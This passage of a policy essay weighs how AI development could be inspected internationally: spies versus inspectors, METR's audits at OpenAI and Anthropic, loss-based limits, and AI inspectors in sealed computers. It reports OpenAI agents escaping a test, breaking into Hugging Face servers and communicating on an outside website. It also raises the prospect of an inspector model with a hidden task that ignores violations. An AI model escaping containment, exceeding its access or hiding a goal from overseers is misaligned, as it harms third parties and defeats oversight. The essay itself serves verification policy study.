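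The AI Frontiers argument also makes it hard to explain why anyone would need inspectors if spies already saw nearly everything inside a rival's laboratories. A government could use those spies to detect violations. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, its own intelligence would be good enough to deter cheating, and the two states could reach an agreement without opening their laboratories. One possible reply is that stealing a method is easier than proving that nobody is running a forbidden experiment, because a spy needs to find only one useful file, while an inspector has to know that no important file is missing. That is fair, but it implies that inspectors would see much more than spies do.

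Besides trade secrets, AI companies hold their customers' conversations and details of their work for armed forces, which would remain sensitive even if the companies' algorithms had already leaked. The inspectors' accounts would also be a new target, since a third country could steal one password and read whatever that inspector could.

AI Frontiers compares its plan with nuclear inspections, in which Russians and Americans counted warheads at each other's bases. An engineer who reads a company's code may be able to use it the next day, whereas counting a warhead does not let anyone build a copy of it. The nuclear treaties also restricted what inspectors could see and photograph.

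The commentary also suggests that if a country refused inspection, its rival could slow it down by sabotaging chip suppliers or corrupting its training data. A country that accepted inspection would have to assume that its rival might sabotage it too if the agreement later collapsed. By then the rival would have learned from years of inspections how the country's data centres worked and who ran them. It could use that knowledge to pick targets, much as American planners reportedly used UNSCOM's files to help choose what to bomb.

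Because spies might steal secrets anyway, inspections do less additional harm, especially when they expose research ideas that would soon spread on their own. That harm is still not small, and governments are unlikely to treat a secret that might leak as one they have already lost.

### Companies and the evaluators they invite

Chemical companies accepted routine inspections under rules that their trade associations helped to write. Drug companies resisted, partly because a visitor could leave with a valuable microbe. AI companies are more like drug companies in this respect, because their products are easy to copy. They will probably accept inspectors that they choose or that their own government regulates, but try to control what those inspectors take away and publish.

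Some of the largest AI companies say they want more outside scrutiny. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify its safety practices and have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside auditors.

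METR, the evaluator that has worked with both companies, has had different problems at each. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that the company had reportedly dictated the terms of this audit and provided data from only one week. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had given the auditors any data about the website, and called for mandatory independent audits. His claim about the single week came from the New York Times. If it is correct, OpenAI limited the auditors as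 a host country does when it chooses which building arms inspectors may enter, and some of the misconduct fell outside the data they received.

News then broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not link it to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said in a public statement that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

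Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and he protested that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers' joint letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

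OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers mishandled confidential information or did authorised work that the company later disliked. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access.

Human inspectors need employees to tell them which records exist and what they mean. Employees who think they could be fired for talking to inspectors will say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for these dismissals. An AI inspector that could read the records itself would depend less on those employees. But the company would still decide which records it got, and an AI inspector given one week of data would have no information about the other weeks.

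Anthropic let METR see a great deal but restricted what it could publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that the report contained redactions and whether they affected the findings, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

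This resembles managed access, except that the secrets are hidden from the readers instead of the inspectors. It works because Anthropic trusts METR more than it trusts its own competitors. A Chinese inspector could not do METR's job, because the Chinese government is one of the readers Anthropic would want to hide the evidence from. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

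### Publishing a number instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies limit AI development according to shared measurements of their models. One of these, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the correct words the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, then:

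loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5.

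On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The two wrote that every leading company should be willing to give up superintelligence if building it meant surrendering human control.

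Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He noted that AI companies rarely share such data and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also explained that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code, does not affect loss. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable.

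The exchange suggests that a company will disclose a sensitive figure when a competitor does the same and the figure does not reveal how the company achieved it. This is a useful precedent for inspections that release only a verdict. But each company measured its own models, so the figures were declarations, like those a host makes before inspectors arrive.

To check them, an inspectorate would need to test the real model on text the company had not seen. It would also have to adjust for differences in how models divide words into pieces, which affect the score. A sealed computer could do all this and release only the score, but the score would not show what the model had learned through reinforcement learning.

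### Easier or harder to accept than people?

AI inspectors might be easier to accept than human ones because the host could keep them after the inspection. A human inspector goes home with everything he has learned. An AI inspector in a sealed computer would give a few yes-or-no answers and then lose its memory. China might accept such an inspector from the United States even if it would refuse an American officer. A company could let the AI inspect its source code without showing the code to any person. The same limits could apply to every host, so governments would not have to argue about an inspector's nationality or previous career.

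AI companies are also used to software reading their files, since their own AI agents do it every day. They would object instead to whoever controlled the inspector, and running the inspector on a sealed computer is meant to let that party see only its answers.

AI inspectors may be harder to accept than human ones. China turned away Nvidia's H20 chip, which it badly needed, amid suspicions about hidden functions that nobody had shown to exist. An AI inspector would invite the same suspicion, and the host would probably be less confident of ever disproving it. The inspector would also read every file it received, and its maker might well be a competitor of the company under inspection.

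A host can expel a human inspector it suspects of spying and let the rest of the team continue. If it lost confidence in an AI model, it would have to reject every copy, and inspections would stop until both sides approved another model. An AI inspector's finding of a violation might be especially hard to accept, because the accused government could not question the AI as it could a human inspector.

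Much of this disagreement comes from people having different kinds of AI inspector in mind. A sealed computer that gives four yes-or-no answers is very different from agents that search a company's live systems and write reports for foreign officials. Hosts would have good reason to prefer the sealed computer to a human team, and the human team to the agents. The sealed computer's advantage over a human team depends on whether it can catch a determined cheat without people reading the files afterwards. If people have to follow up most of the cases it flags, the host faces the risks of both the computer and a human team.

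The two cases also make different assumptions about whether a host can be sure that only the agreed answer leaves the room. Engineers can test this, because it depends more on chips, walls and guards than on the AI model. It is harder to tell whether anyone can rule out a hidden task in the model. That matters less to the host if the room is secure, but the inspectorate would still need to know, because a model with a hidden task might ignore violations.

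Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites before it promoted managed access, and governments could test AI inspectors in a similar way. They could fill a mock laboratory with invented secrets and a few deliberate violations, then have one team try to smuggle the secrets out through the AI inspector while another tried to hide the violations from it. The results would give both governments a better idea of the risks before either opened a real laboratory.
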